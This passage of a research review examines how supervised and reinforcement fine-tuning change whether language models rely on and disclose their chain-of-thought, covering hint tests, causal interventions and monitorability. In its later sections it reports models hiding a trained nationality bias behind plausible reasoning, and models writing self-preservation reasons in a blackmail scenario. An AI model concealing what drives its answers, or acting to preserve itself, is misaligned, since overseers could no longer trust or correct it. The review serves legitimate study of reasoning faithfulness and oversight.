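The transplants do not show which part of the reasoning helped. If a chain ends with a verdict such as "poor overall", the untrained model could turn that into a number without using the analysis before it, much as Garcia's models copied the answer line. Some of the benefit may also come from more consistent scoring. When the team averaged 512 scores per image from an untrained model, the average often performed as well as a single score from the trained model on datasets that neither had trained on. On the training dataset, averaging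 left a clear gap, so the trained models had learned more than consistency there.

Li and colleagues say that the chain accounts for most of the gain at 32B, but the trained model scores almost as well with filler in its place. Its correlation is 0.819 with its own reasoning, 0.806 with filler, and 0.659 with the untrained model's reasoning. Most of the drop to 0.659 therefore seems to come from following poor reasoning, and little of it from missing the good reasoning. The larger model's scores are easier to change through the text, but it hardly needs the text to score well. The team trained only one model of this size, and two of its results, 0.819 and 0.792, are identical on KADID-10k and KonIQ-10k, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

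Another of their tests is less informative. They fitted a probe for image quality to the activations at the end of the reasoning, then shifted those activations by up to one point on a five-point scale. The rank correlation changed by at most 0.005. But this measure could miss a real effect, because a shift that raised every score equally would leave the order of the images unchanged. The shift also had just as little effect on the untrained models, even though swapped text had almost completely determined their scores.

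Another experiment tested whether the reward would strengthen an irrelevant shortcut. The prompt included a neutral sentence, repeated eight times for most highly rated images and appearing once for most poorly rated ones. After training, the model's correlation was 0.891 when this pattern held and 0.594 when it was reversed. A control model that saw the same sentences in random order stayed at about 0.82 in both cases. On the same image, the longer text raised the trained model's score by 0.587 points but lowered the untrained model's by 0.034.

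This experiment has scores from before training and a matched control, which Chen and colleagues' test with altered MATH problems lacks, so it shows that the reward created the dependence on the cue. It does not show whether the cue affected the score directly or through the reasoning. Li and colleagues also limit their main conclusion to how models produce scores after training, because writing the reasoning may have helped the models learn during training.

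### Addition after supervised, preference and reinforcement training

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a different pattern in three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released each stage of its training. The first checkpoint had gone through SFT. The second had also gone through DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and the third had gone through RLVR as well. Each checkpoint was asked to add numbers of two, four or six digits.

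On 77 of the longer problems, each checkpoint answered from reasoning written by all three. Reasoning from the RLVR checkpoint led to higher accuracy whichever checkpoint read it, and for any given text the three readers did about equally well. A separate replay on 100 shorter problems gives the size of the effect:

| Reader | SFT reasoning | RLVR reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 89% | 96% | 99% |
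| RLVR checkpoint | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The better chains helped the SFT reader by 7 points and the RLVR reader by 4. The 95% confidence interval for that −3-point difference runs from −8 to 1, so RLVR may have made the model slightly less sensitive to text quality or may have had no such effect. In the image-scoring study, by contrast, the writing effect almost vanished at 7B.

Both readers did best with no reasoning, so on these problems the RLVR text was better mainly because it lowered accuracy less. Dalton looked at ten problems that both checkpoints could answer directly but where the SFT reasoning led to a wrong answer. After reading that reasoning, the SFT checkpoint gave the same wrong answer all ten times, while the RLVR checkpoint did so seven times and gave the right answer three times. These results, like those from the untrained image scorers, show that a model can follow reasoning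 it does not need.

The main comparison covered harder problems, and there reasoning did help. On the 290 problems that both checkpoints finished with and without reasoning, accuracy was:

| Checkpoint | Answer only | With reasoning | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.6% | 89.0% | 2.4 points |
| RLVR | 86.9% | 93.1% | 6.2 points |

Accuracy hardly changed between the SFT and RLVR checkpoints when the model answered directly, but it improved when the model reasoned first, as would be expected if the gain came through the written reasoning. However, the benefit of reasoning was 3.8 points larger for the RLVR checkpoint, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7 (p = 0.255), so the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit itself was significant for the RLVR checkpoint and not for the SFT checkpoint, but that does not establish that it was larger for RLVR.

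The sample also leaves out unfinished responses, and the RLVR checkpoint often failed to stop writing. It finished 63 of 128 six-digit problems both with and without reasoning, while the SFT checkpoint finished 127. If a model tends to keep writing when its reasoning goes wrong, leaving out those cases makes its reasoning look more useful than it is.

### Which stage made the written carries matter?

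Dalton also measured the importance of individual statements, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". The method keeps a chain fixed, stops the model from attending to one statement, and records how much the model's predictions for a later step or the answer change. Statements that applied a carry had more effect at the DPO and RLVR checkpoints than at the SFT checkpoint. Repetitions of the problem and pure formatting, such as separators, had little effect at any of the three checkpoints.

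Most of this change came before RLVR, the stage that rewards final answers, so it is not clear that such a reward teaches a model to use its intermediate results. Averaged across all kinds of statement, hiding one changed the predictions in the next step by 0.751 nats at the SFT checkpoint, 1.315 after DPO and 1.424 after RLVR. About 84% of the increase therefore came before RLVR. DPO brought no comparable gain in accuracy. On the problems it finished, the DPO checkpoint was 2.6 points less accurate with reasoning than without, although that difference could be due to chance.

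The importance score is also limited because it measures any change in the predicted probabilities. Such changes tend to look larger when a model is more confident to begin with, so training that only sharpened the predictions could raise the score. On average, hiding a statement did not make the original answer less likely. The score shows how sensitive the predictions are to the text, and that sensitivity could be useful, harmful or neither.

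A further test let the models continue writing while a statement remained hidden. Hiding the use of a carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement, probably because the line before it usually gave the same carry. Dalton then hid both lines. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Two random lines hidden | Both carry lines hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
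| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| RLVR | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Written carries clearly mattered to the answer, but this table does not show that RLVR made them matter more. The SFT checkpoint scored 32 points lower with the carries hidden than with random lines hidden, and the RLVR checkpoint scored 25 points lower. The sample was small. Dalton lists 51 problems for this analysis, though these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 28. Hiding the carries also changed unrelated digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so it disrupted more than a single carry.

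Even a clear difference between the last two checkpoints would have been hard to attribute to the reward, because each stage also used different data and settings. Dalton acknowledges this, and notes that results from one model family and mostly one task may not hold for others.

### A more ideal causal structure with a smaller reasoning effect

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about RLVR in *Correlation or Causation*, which extended Bao and colleagues' earlier causal-graph experiments to reasoning models. They called the causal structure ideal when randomising the written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy and a wrong suggestion in the prompt did not.

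QwQ-32B, trained mainly with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with RLVR and other methods, each had the ideal structure on five of six tasks. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each had it on three. These are finished models with different training histories, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLVR.

The team's own training run is more informative. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematical word problems, and tested it before and after 2,000 steps. Each effect in this table is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the largest possible fall:

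| Task | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of wrong suggestion | Ideal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | no → no |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | no → no |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | no → yes |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | no → yes |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | yes → yes |
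| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | no → yes |

The number of ideal structures rose from one to four, but the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The new ideal structures appeared because wrong suggestions lost their influence. On MATH500 and ProofWriter, the model became "more ideal" even though its answers became less sensitive to the reasoning. Addition, where that sensitivity rose most, never qualified as ideal. LogiQA qualified because the effect of the suggestion fell by only 1.2 points but was no longer statistically significant.

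The result is good evidence that RLVR can train a model to resist bad suggestions, which is valuable. But as in the earlier experiments, a model could ignore the suggestion and still answer from the question without using its written steps. Fu and colleagues infer from the suggestion's lack of effect that there is no direct path from question to answer, which their experiment cannot establish.

The measured effect also depends on which text is replaced. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter solution. Replacing the thinking with random content while keeping the solution had an effect of at most 1.9%, whereas replacing the solution had an effect of between 8.3% and 72.1%. These results do not show that the thinking is decorative. It may have determined what the model wrote in the solution, and the test could not detect that influence because it kept the solution fixed.

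### Answers that contradict their reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*) looked for cases where a model's reasoning openly disagreed with its final answer. They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who scored individual steps. The Apple team used GRPO to train the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on questions about counting and spatial relations. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the right format alone. At successive checkpoints, a language model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer.

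As training went on, accuracy generally rose while the reasoning and the answer agreed less often. This happened on both ordinary questions and those with misleading captions. Adding geometry problems to the training data improved accuracy on most benchmarks but did not stop the decline in agreement. Training on a mixture of correct and incorrect captions made the model much harder to mislead with a caption, but it did not stop the decline either. The random seed sometimes affected results more than the choice of training data did, so small differences between runs mean little.

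The team calls this property faithfulness, but defines it as consistency between the written reasoning and the answer. A fall in consistency suggests that the model is reaching more answers without using its written reasoning, but high consistency does not rule this out. If the reasoning concludes that a car faces left and the model answers "right", the answer did not follow the written conclusion. If the model answers "left", it might have used the reasoning, or it might have decided on "left" first and written an argument to match.

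Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in five publicly available models, all built on the same Qwen model and trained with reinforcement learning by other groups. They started each model's reasoning with a false claim. Some models still answered correctly, but their text often continued to support the claim. The models that best resisted false claims also gave the answers least consistent with their written reasoning. As in the image-scoring swaps, better performance was associated with ignoring bad text, and here readers could still see that text in the reasoning.

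The models often didn't need written reasoning to answer these visual questions. Replacing the reasoning with a short, empty remark made one of the five models, ViGoRL-Spatial, more accurate on all five benchmarks, by 0.97 to 5.18 points. The largest drop in accuracy among the other four models was 2.25 points. Removing the reasoning did lower the models' confidence in their answers.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the full reward only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it, which helped preserve consistency. But when they combined this reward with the misleading and helpful captions, training collapsed onto examples where the model could earn the reward by following a correct caption. Even without that problem, a model could learn from this reward to make its text agree with an answer it had reached directly, which would improve agreement without increasing reliance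 on the reasoning.

Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google were more consistent than the open ones and harder to mislead. Growing inconsistency is therefore not inevitable in capable vision-language models, but OpenAI and Google have not published enough about how they trained these models to show what prevents it.

### Why these experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A model that scores an image can still see the image when it answers, so training can teach it to judge quality directly. Its accuracy without reasoning improved sharply in the image-scoring experiment. By contrast, the model that went through later training stages was almost as accurate without reasoning before those stages as after them, so there was no comparable improvement in direct answering to displace the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also found that reasoning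 helped on some text tasks, while direct answering did as well on others.

But task difficulty alone doesn't explain whether a model follows its written reasoning. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through to the answer less often on easier tasks, yet Dalton's SFT checkpoint copied ten wrong results on problems that it could answer correctly without help. Those chains led all the way to the wrong answer, and a model may be more likely to follow such a chain than one with a single altered step, which it can correct as it continues.

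The measures can disagree even for the same model and problems. In Dalton's replay, the RLVR checkpoint was right 98% of the time with no reasoning, 17% with the first two thirds of its own reasoning and 95% with all of it. Half-finished column sums seem to disrupt an answer that was available at the start, and later steps seem to restore it. A truncation measure such as CIR would probably show a large effect, because confidence in the answer is low for much of the chain. But CIR leaves out the probability before the first token, so it would not reflect the model's ability to answer almost every problem without the chain.

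The starting model matters too. Fu and colleagues also ran GRPO on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Over 2,000 steps, the average effect of random reasoning across the six tasks rose from about 41% to 65%, while it fell slightly in the instruction-tuned version. Most of the increase came from arithmetic, and on addition the effect rose from 5% to 98%. The base model had barely used its written sums before this training, so its reliance on them could grow far more. This suggests that the same kind of reward can strengthen reliance in one version of a model and barely change it in another, as the conditional view predicts.

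## Supervised fine-tuning on answers and on reasoning traces

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example text before they apply RLVR with a final-answer reward. This supervised training can teach the model to write useful reasoning steps, but it can also make the steps decorative before RLVR begins.

### What each training target teaches

SFT can train a model on answers alone, on reasoning alone or on both. Answer-only training strengthens the direct path from question to answer, so the model may already have a good answer before it writes any reasoning. The model's reasoning may also get worse, because the training text contains no examples of it.

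Training on reasoning alone teaches the model to produce a worked solution from the question, which is only the first half of the mediated path. The model gets no practice at turning a solution into an answer, so its reliance on the reasoning should grow only if it already tends to follow what it writes. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because the last line of a solution often states the result and the model also practises using earlier steps to write later ones.

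Training on both reasoning traces and answers minimises −log P(c | q) − log P(a | q, c), where q is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer. The second term can teach the model to rely more on the question or on the reasoning, because the model sees both when it predicts the answer. This term is also a small part of the total. If a solution has 198 reasoning tokens and two answer tokens, all weighted equally, the answer supplies 1% of the training targets.

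A model can therefore match every training example perfectly while skipping a step internally. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study this with chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model can predict the 96 by subtracting 19 from the 18 in the written step, which gives −1, or 96 modulo 97. It can also work out the whole expression from the question and ignore the 18. Both methods give the right answer on every correct chain, so both reach zero loss. If we change the 18 to 30, a model that uses the step answers 11, while a model that ignores it still answers 96.

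### How unreliable steps lose their effect

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two million chains of this kind. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote *RAGEN-2*. Each chain ended with the correct answer to the original question, but the team sometimes corrupted the text before it. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the question, and with probability ε₂ they replaced the product in the written step. When the question and the step then point to different answers, the odds that the question is right and the step wrong are

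(1 − ε₁)ε₂ to ε₁(1 − ε₂).

If the team corrupts 1% of questions and 10% of steps, the odds are 11 to 1 that the question is the correct one when the two conflict, so a model that minimises its loss should rely on the question. If the rates are swapped, it should rely on the step.

The team measured reliance by putting a random number into the written step and counting how often the model's preferred answer stayed the same. Models trained on clean chains almost always changed their preferred answer, so they were using the step. The same was true at low ε₂, but the share of unchanged answers rose steeply once ε₂ passed a threshold that depended on ε₁.

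The threshold was somewhat higher than ε₁, so the models kept using the step even when the question had become slightly more reliable than the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since using the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. To check, they trained models on longer questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, where skipping the step takes three operations. These models tolerated more errors in the steps before they stopped using them. Further runs with the step placed before the question suggested that simplicity mattered rather than position in the text.

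Reliance on the reasoning step could also change during a single training run. With 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, the model first learned to use the step, then made almost uniform predictions whenever the question and the step disagreed, and finally answered from the question. With both rates at 10%, it stayed in the second phase. With 10% of questions and 1% of steps corrupted, it kept using the step. The first run, which ended with the model skipping the step, is a clear case of erosion without a final-answer reward.

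The uncertain phase could produce a false positive in a reliance test. Altering the step changes the model's preferred answer, which looks like reliance, but the new answer does not follow from the altered step. A test would have to check whether the new answer is the one the altered step implies.

In a blog post about these experiments, Zhong suggests that training on reasoning with few errors may turn a model that matches patterns into one that uses its written steps, but adds that this is untested outside the synthetic task. A pretrained language model, by contrast, can already answer many questions directly, so using the steps may not be simpler, and clean training data might do less to keep it relying on them.

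### Fine-tuning on answers and on general conversation

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide early evidence about training on answers alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on MedQA (US medical licensing exam questions), CosmosQA (common-sense questions about short passages) and GSM8K. The training targets for MedQA and CosmosQA contained no reasoning. The team wanted to train on GSM8K the same way, but found it hard to improve accuracy and used the dataset's worked solutions instead. This suggests that it is hard to train models to answer GSM8K questions without reasoning.

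The original and fine-tuned models then wrote reasoning for questions from these datasets and a fourth, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. The team cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, or replaced the later steps with dots, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama's answers generally stayed the same more often, so they depended less on the later steps. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fine-tuning changed this rate little.

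A third test reworded the later steps without changing their meaning. The rewording changed Llama's answers more often, on average, after training on the same two datasets. Lobo and colleagues count this as a further loss of faithfulness because answers should depend on the logic and not the wording. But the result does not fit well with a general loss of reliance on the steps, since the wording of later steps should not affect a model that ignores them.

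The researchers suggest that GPT-4 changed less than Llama because a larger model generalises better and needs smaller weight changes to learn a new task, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 had little reliance on its reasoning to lose, since its answers barely depended on how much of the reasoning remained even before fine-tuning. The training methods also differed. The team trained Llama through a small add-on to a compressed copy of the model, and trained the GPT models through OpenAI's service.

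Llama's reasoning also became worse, which could explain part of the result. Lobo and colleagues give an example in which the model diagnoses a man with a painful eye and blurred vision. The original model wrote six steps and identified a sign of herpes simplex keratitis, but then chose herpes zoster keratitis. After training on CosmosQA, the model wrote ten steps that mostly repeated the man's symptoms, and chose the same diagnosis. Cutting this text short could hardly change the answer because the later steps add nothing. Each model was tested on its own reasoning, so the results cannot distinguish whether training made the reasoning worse or made the model rely on it less.

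Llama was more likely to rely on its reasoning after the GSM8K run, which trained it on worked solutions. Comparing this run with the answer-only runs doesn't establish that worked solutions preserve that reliance, because the learning rate for MedQA was 20 times the rate for GSM8K and the MedQA training set was larger. The model probably changed much less during the GSM8K run, whatever the targets contained.

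Answer-only fine-tuning resembles a final-answer reward in that only the answer counts. But unlike RLVR, it cannot reinforce useful reasoning, so the Llama result is weak evidence about the effects of RLVR.

General chat training falls somewhere between these cases, because the targets are whole replies and only some contain reasoning. Bao and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two chat models built on it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. They intervened on the reasoning and the instructions in the same way as in their main experiment. The table gives the average change in accuracy from each kind of intervention across the six tasks, along with overall accuracy:

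| Training | Effect of reasoning | Effect of instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.204 | 0.111 | 31.3% |
| SFT | 0.179 | 0.156 | 30.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 27.5% |

On average, SFT weakened the effect of the reasoning and strengthened that of the instructions, and DPO then weakened both. The changes differed greatly between tasks. On multiplication, the effect of the reasoning fell from 0.164 in the base model to 0.091 after SFT and 0.026 after DPO, while on GSM8K it hardly changed until DPO. Most of the increase in the effect of the instructions after SFT came from LogiQA, where that effect rose from 0.001 to 0.200.

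Part of the decline may reflect lower accuracy, because a model that gets fewer answers right has fewer correct answers that corrupted reasoning could turn wrong. Fu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with each effect expressed as a share of the largest possible change, which helps to correct for this. SFT still weakened the effect of the reasoning and strengthened that of the instructions. The reported effect of reasoning after DPO is 0.138, the same number as on the old scale, so it is unclear whether that decline remains after the correction.

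Neither chat model was trained on a final-answer reward, so these results show only that other kinds of post-training can also weaken reliance on the chain of thought. This is not a general rule for SFT, since Fu and colleagues found no significant causal change between Qwen-32B-Instruct and a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Worked explanations before RLVR

Yu and colleagues tested whether a little supervised training on reasoning before RLVR would change RLVR's effects. They chose eight tasks on which RLVR alone had left CIR and SR close to zero, including rotating a grid, counting the ones in a binary number, and solving small sudokus and problems from the board game Go. They asked o3-mini to explain solutions as if teaching a student, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these explanations.

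The training targets left out the separate answer field that followed each explanation. They could still contain the result, because an explanation that works through a grid operation by operation ends with the finished grid. After this SFT, the team ran RLVR with the usual final-answer reward. The approximate values at the end were:

| Explanations used in SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
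| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without explanations and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of explanations. Qwen2.5-1.5B also ended with higher CIR and SR when it first trained on 8 or 64 explanations.

CIR and SR were high after SFT and kept rising during RLVR, whereas both fell in the run without explanations. The same reward on the same tasks therefore raised or lowered reliance depending on the starting model. This strongly supports the conditional view and is hard to explain if final-answer rewards always reduce reliance.

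Yu and colleagues lean towards the view that the explanations gave the model a method it lacked, rather than teaching it to rely on its reasoning. They hypothesized that the model could not reliably write the reasoning these tasks required because it was too unlike what the model normally produced. The increase in accuracy fits this hypothesis, because it suggests that the new reasoning contained something useful that the model had not learned from the reward alone.

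The model's reliance on its reasoning could then have grown without any change in how it used the text. Before SFT, its reasoning about a grid only restated the list of operations, so the answer could not be read from it. After training on 64 explanations followed by RLVR, the model wrote out the grid after each operation. A model equally inclined to follow its reasoning would depend more on the written-out grids than on the restated list.

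However, training on only two or eight explanations raised the final SR from below 0.1 to almost 0.5, and two seem too few to teach a method for sudoku or Go. So few examples probably prompted the model to write out calculations it could already do. Once it sampled such solutions, RLVR could reinforce the ones that worked. CIR rose less with these small sets than with 64 explanations, so the larger set may have taught the model more than to write out its calculations.

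A change in layout could also have raised CIR, since a solution that ends with the finished grid can score highly even if the model only copies the last line. SR is less open to this objection because it excludes exact copies of the answer. Giving o3-mini's explanations to the untrained model and altering a step would have tested whether the model had lacked only the method. If its answers followed the altered step, it already tended to rely on good reasoning.

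### Wrong reasoning followed by right answers

Developers often select training solutions by whether the final answer is correct, as DeepSeek did for R1. This removes solutions with wrong answers but can keep those that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step. In the small transformers, such errors made the written step lose its effect.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, created such errors on purpose in a real language model, OLMo-2-1B, and then applied RLVR. They took worked solutions from GSM8K and inserted one of six types of mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing or using a number that appears nowhere in the problem. They put the mistake in either the first or the last equation and recalculated everything after it. They then paired reasoning and answers in three ways:

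- wrong reasoning with the wrong answer it led to;
- wrong reasoning with the right answer;
- right reasoning with a wrong answer.

The share of corrupted solutions ranged from 10% to 100%. With one clean training set for comparison, this made 361 versions of the model. The team then trained each version with GRPO on the original GSM8K questions. The scores below are the percentage of test problems for which at least one of two attempts was correct:

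| Supervised training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Entirely corrupted GSM8K solutions, average | 13.8% | about 60% |

Before GRPO, training on correct reasoning with wrong answers lowered scores the most, and training on wrong reasoning with correct answers lowered them the least. The worst single version scored almost zero. This suggests that SFT can teach a model to give an answer that does not follow from its reasoning, even when the reasoning is correct.

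Training on wrong reasoning with right answers should push the model towards the direct path, because it lowers its loss by disregarding the written result, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the miscounted apples. But when the mistake in Misra's examples was in the last equation, every earlier result was still correct, and the model could have used those results and redone the final calculation. That may be one reason this pairing did less harm.

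GRPO removed nearly all of these differences in accuracy. Misra and colleagues pool most of their results across the three pairings, but the worst version overall finished only 1.83 points below the one that had started from correct solutions. The 120 versions trained on wrong reasoning with right answers must therefore all have finished within that margin.

The paper's title claims that reinforcement learning "unlearns" the corrupted reasoning, but the team inferred this from accuracy. They do not report whether the reasoning was correct after GRPO, or whether altering it changed the answer. A model could have recovered its accuracy either by writing correct steps and using them, or by still writing wrong steps and answering without them.

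The first explanation is more likely on GSM8K. Garcia found that Qwen2.5-3B, a larger model, solved only 6% of these problems without written reasoning, and Lobo and colleagues had trouble improving accuracy by training on the answers alone. A model with one billion parameters probably could not have reached 60% by answering directly, even with two attempts. Skipping the step was much easier for Wang and colleagues' transformers, which had to learn only one extra operation to do it. The two studies are therefore compatible, since faulty steps may lead a model to ignore its reasoning mainly when it can learn to do without it.

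Misra's models could be used to test directly whether SFT has a lasting effect on how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning. Two of the pairings contain the same wrong reasoning, but the answer follows from it in one and contradicts it in the other. If the models trained on the contradictory pairs still ignored altered reasoning steps more often after GRPO, SFT would have weakened the link between reasoning and answer in a way that the reward did not repair, even if both groups of models were equally accurate.

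Misra and colleagues also replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line examples that asked for the sum of two numbers and contained almost no reasoning. In one version the stated sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After SFT on eight of these false sums, GRPO brought the score to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after training on the full set of correct solutions. They conclude that SFT mainly teaches the model the form of a solution, and that during reinforcement learning the model finds the reasoning that works.

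Some of that advantage may come from the scoring. The scoring program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model that went straight to GRPO wrote poorly formatted text, so its score of 35% may partly reflect correct answers that the program missed. With 32 attempts per problem, that model produced at least one accepted answer 80.1% of the time, and SFT beforehand raised this rate by less than 10 points.

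They also report almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO. This adds little, because the versions trained on GSM8K solutions all reached nearly the same final accuracy, leaving almost no variation to explain.

The false sums make it harder to tell what o3-mini's explanations contributed in Yu and colleagues' experiment. If eight wrong examples can prepare a model for GSM8K, some of the benefit of the explanations may also have come from their form. But form alone does not easily explain why 64 explanations led to more reliance than two or eight. The tasks also differ. OLMo-2-1B could solve some GSM8K problems before this training, so it may have needed only a consistent way to write its solutions, while Qwen2.5-3B may have lacked a usable written method for some of the puzzles. Yu and colleagues did not train on incorrect explanations, which would have shown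 how much the content mattered.

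## Whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning disclose what shaped the answer

The experiments so far tested whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. Someone who reads the reasoning to oversee a model also wants to know whether it mentions what influenced the answer. Rewarding only the final answer gives no credit for mentioning an influence, yet some studies have found that models mention influences more often after a little reinforcement learning.

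### What the hint test measures

In the hint test, the prompt includes a cue that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. The cue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, or a line of metadata listing B as the answer. If the model answers B with the cue and something else without it, the cue probably influenced the answer. A second model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the cue.

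This procedure leaves the reasoning unchanged, so it tests whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, not whether the answer depends on the reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. In every setting, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that, according to the judge, did not acknowledge the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots and left the hint in the prompt, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The answers that changed had depended on reasoning that the hint test labelled unfaithful.

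They also measured direct and indirect effects, as Paul and colleagues did, but changed the question by adding the hint. The direct effect is how much the hint in the prompt raises the probability of the hinted answer when the reasoning comes from a run without the hint. The indirect effect is how much reasoning written with the hint raises that probability when the hint is removed from the prompt.

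When the hint was the professor's remark, reasoning that never acknowledged it still had a statistically significant indirect effect for all three models on all three tasks. This indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. When metadata gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

However, the judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements that human annotators found, so some of the reasoning counted as silent did mention the hint. The dots test gave similar results when Zaman and Srivastava kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. The indirect effect may also include some copying, because reasoning written after a hint can state the hinted answer, and Garcia's models often copied a stated answer.

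Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran a version of this experiment that is less open to both objections. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's remark suggesting a wrong answer made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they chose by hand one chain that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the remark. They put the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the remark and had the model continue from there 100 times, then repeated this with one more sentence of the chain each time.

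The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual, which would be surprising if the model were only copying a conclusion at the end. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the team chose chains that ended at the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might also have made the model more likely to choose it.

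Models can also state an influence in their reasoning that had almost no effect on what they did. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The team removed these sentences and regenerated the text after them until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed how often each outcome occurred, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

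### A loan officer that never cites nationality

*Do models say what they learn?*, an informal write-up, describes an unusually direct experiment in which a final-answer reward taught a model to use a cue. Its authors call the research preliminary and below publication standard. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, write an analysis of each applicant and then recommend approval or rejection. Using GRPO, they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The reward also covered the format of the response, but not the content of the analysis.

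The model learned the rule within about 150 steps. On 2,000 new applicants, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality, yet its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and mostly in a summary of the applicant's details.

The reasoning still changed with nationality. One 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model called the shortfall a minor concern and approved the loan when the application described him as Canadian, but called it a sign of financial strain and rejected him when the application described him as American.

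To test whether nationality affected the recommendation directly or through the reasoning, the researchers collected 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If nationality had affected them directly, nearly all would have changed. The reasoning was therefore not decorative, even though it omitted the nationality that influenced the recommendation.

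This doesn't show that training increased the model's reliance on its reasoning, because the write-up gives no result for the same swap before training. The model may also have chosen a recommendation as soon as it read the nationality and then written an analysis to justify it. The analysis usually ended with a verdict on whether the applicant would repay, so the recommendation only had to agree with that verdict.

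The reward did not teach the model to state its rule. A slanted analysis led to the right recommendation as reliably as an honest one would have, so honesty earned no extra reward. The model also hardly ever cited nationality before training, so RLVR had few such responses to reinforce. As a chat model, it had probably learned not to cite nationality as a reason to refuse someone a loan.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other attributes, including age, education, occupation and income. Disclosure generally changed little and remained low, except when the rule concerned whether income exceeded expenses. The small changes went in the direction that the reasoning part of the gradient predicts. After training, the model cited the attribute more often if citing it had been associated with correct answers in the starting model, and less often if it had been associated with wrong ones.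 The measurements are rough because a judge had to decide whether each response used the attribute or only mentioned it.

### Early gains that depend on the training data

Disclosure has risen in other training runs. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), two papers from 2025 both found that monitorability often improved early in RLVR without any reward for it, but frequently plateaued or declined with longer training. The two papers are *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues) and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues).

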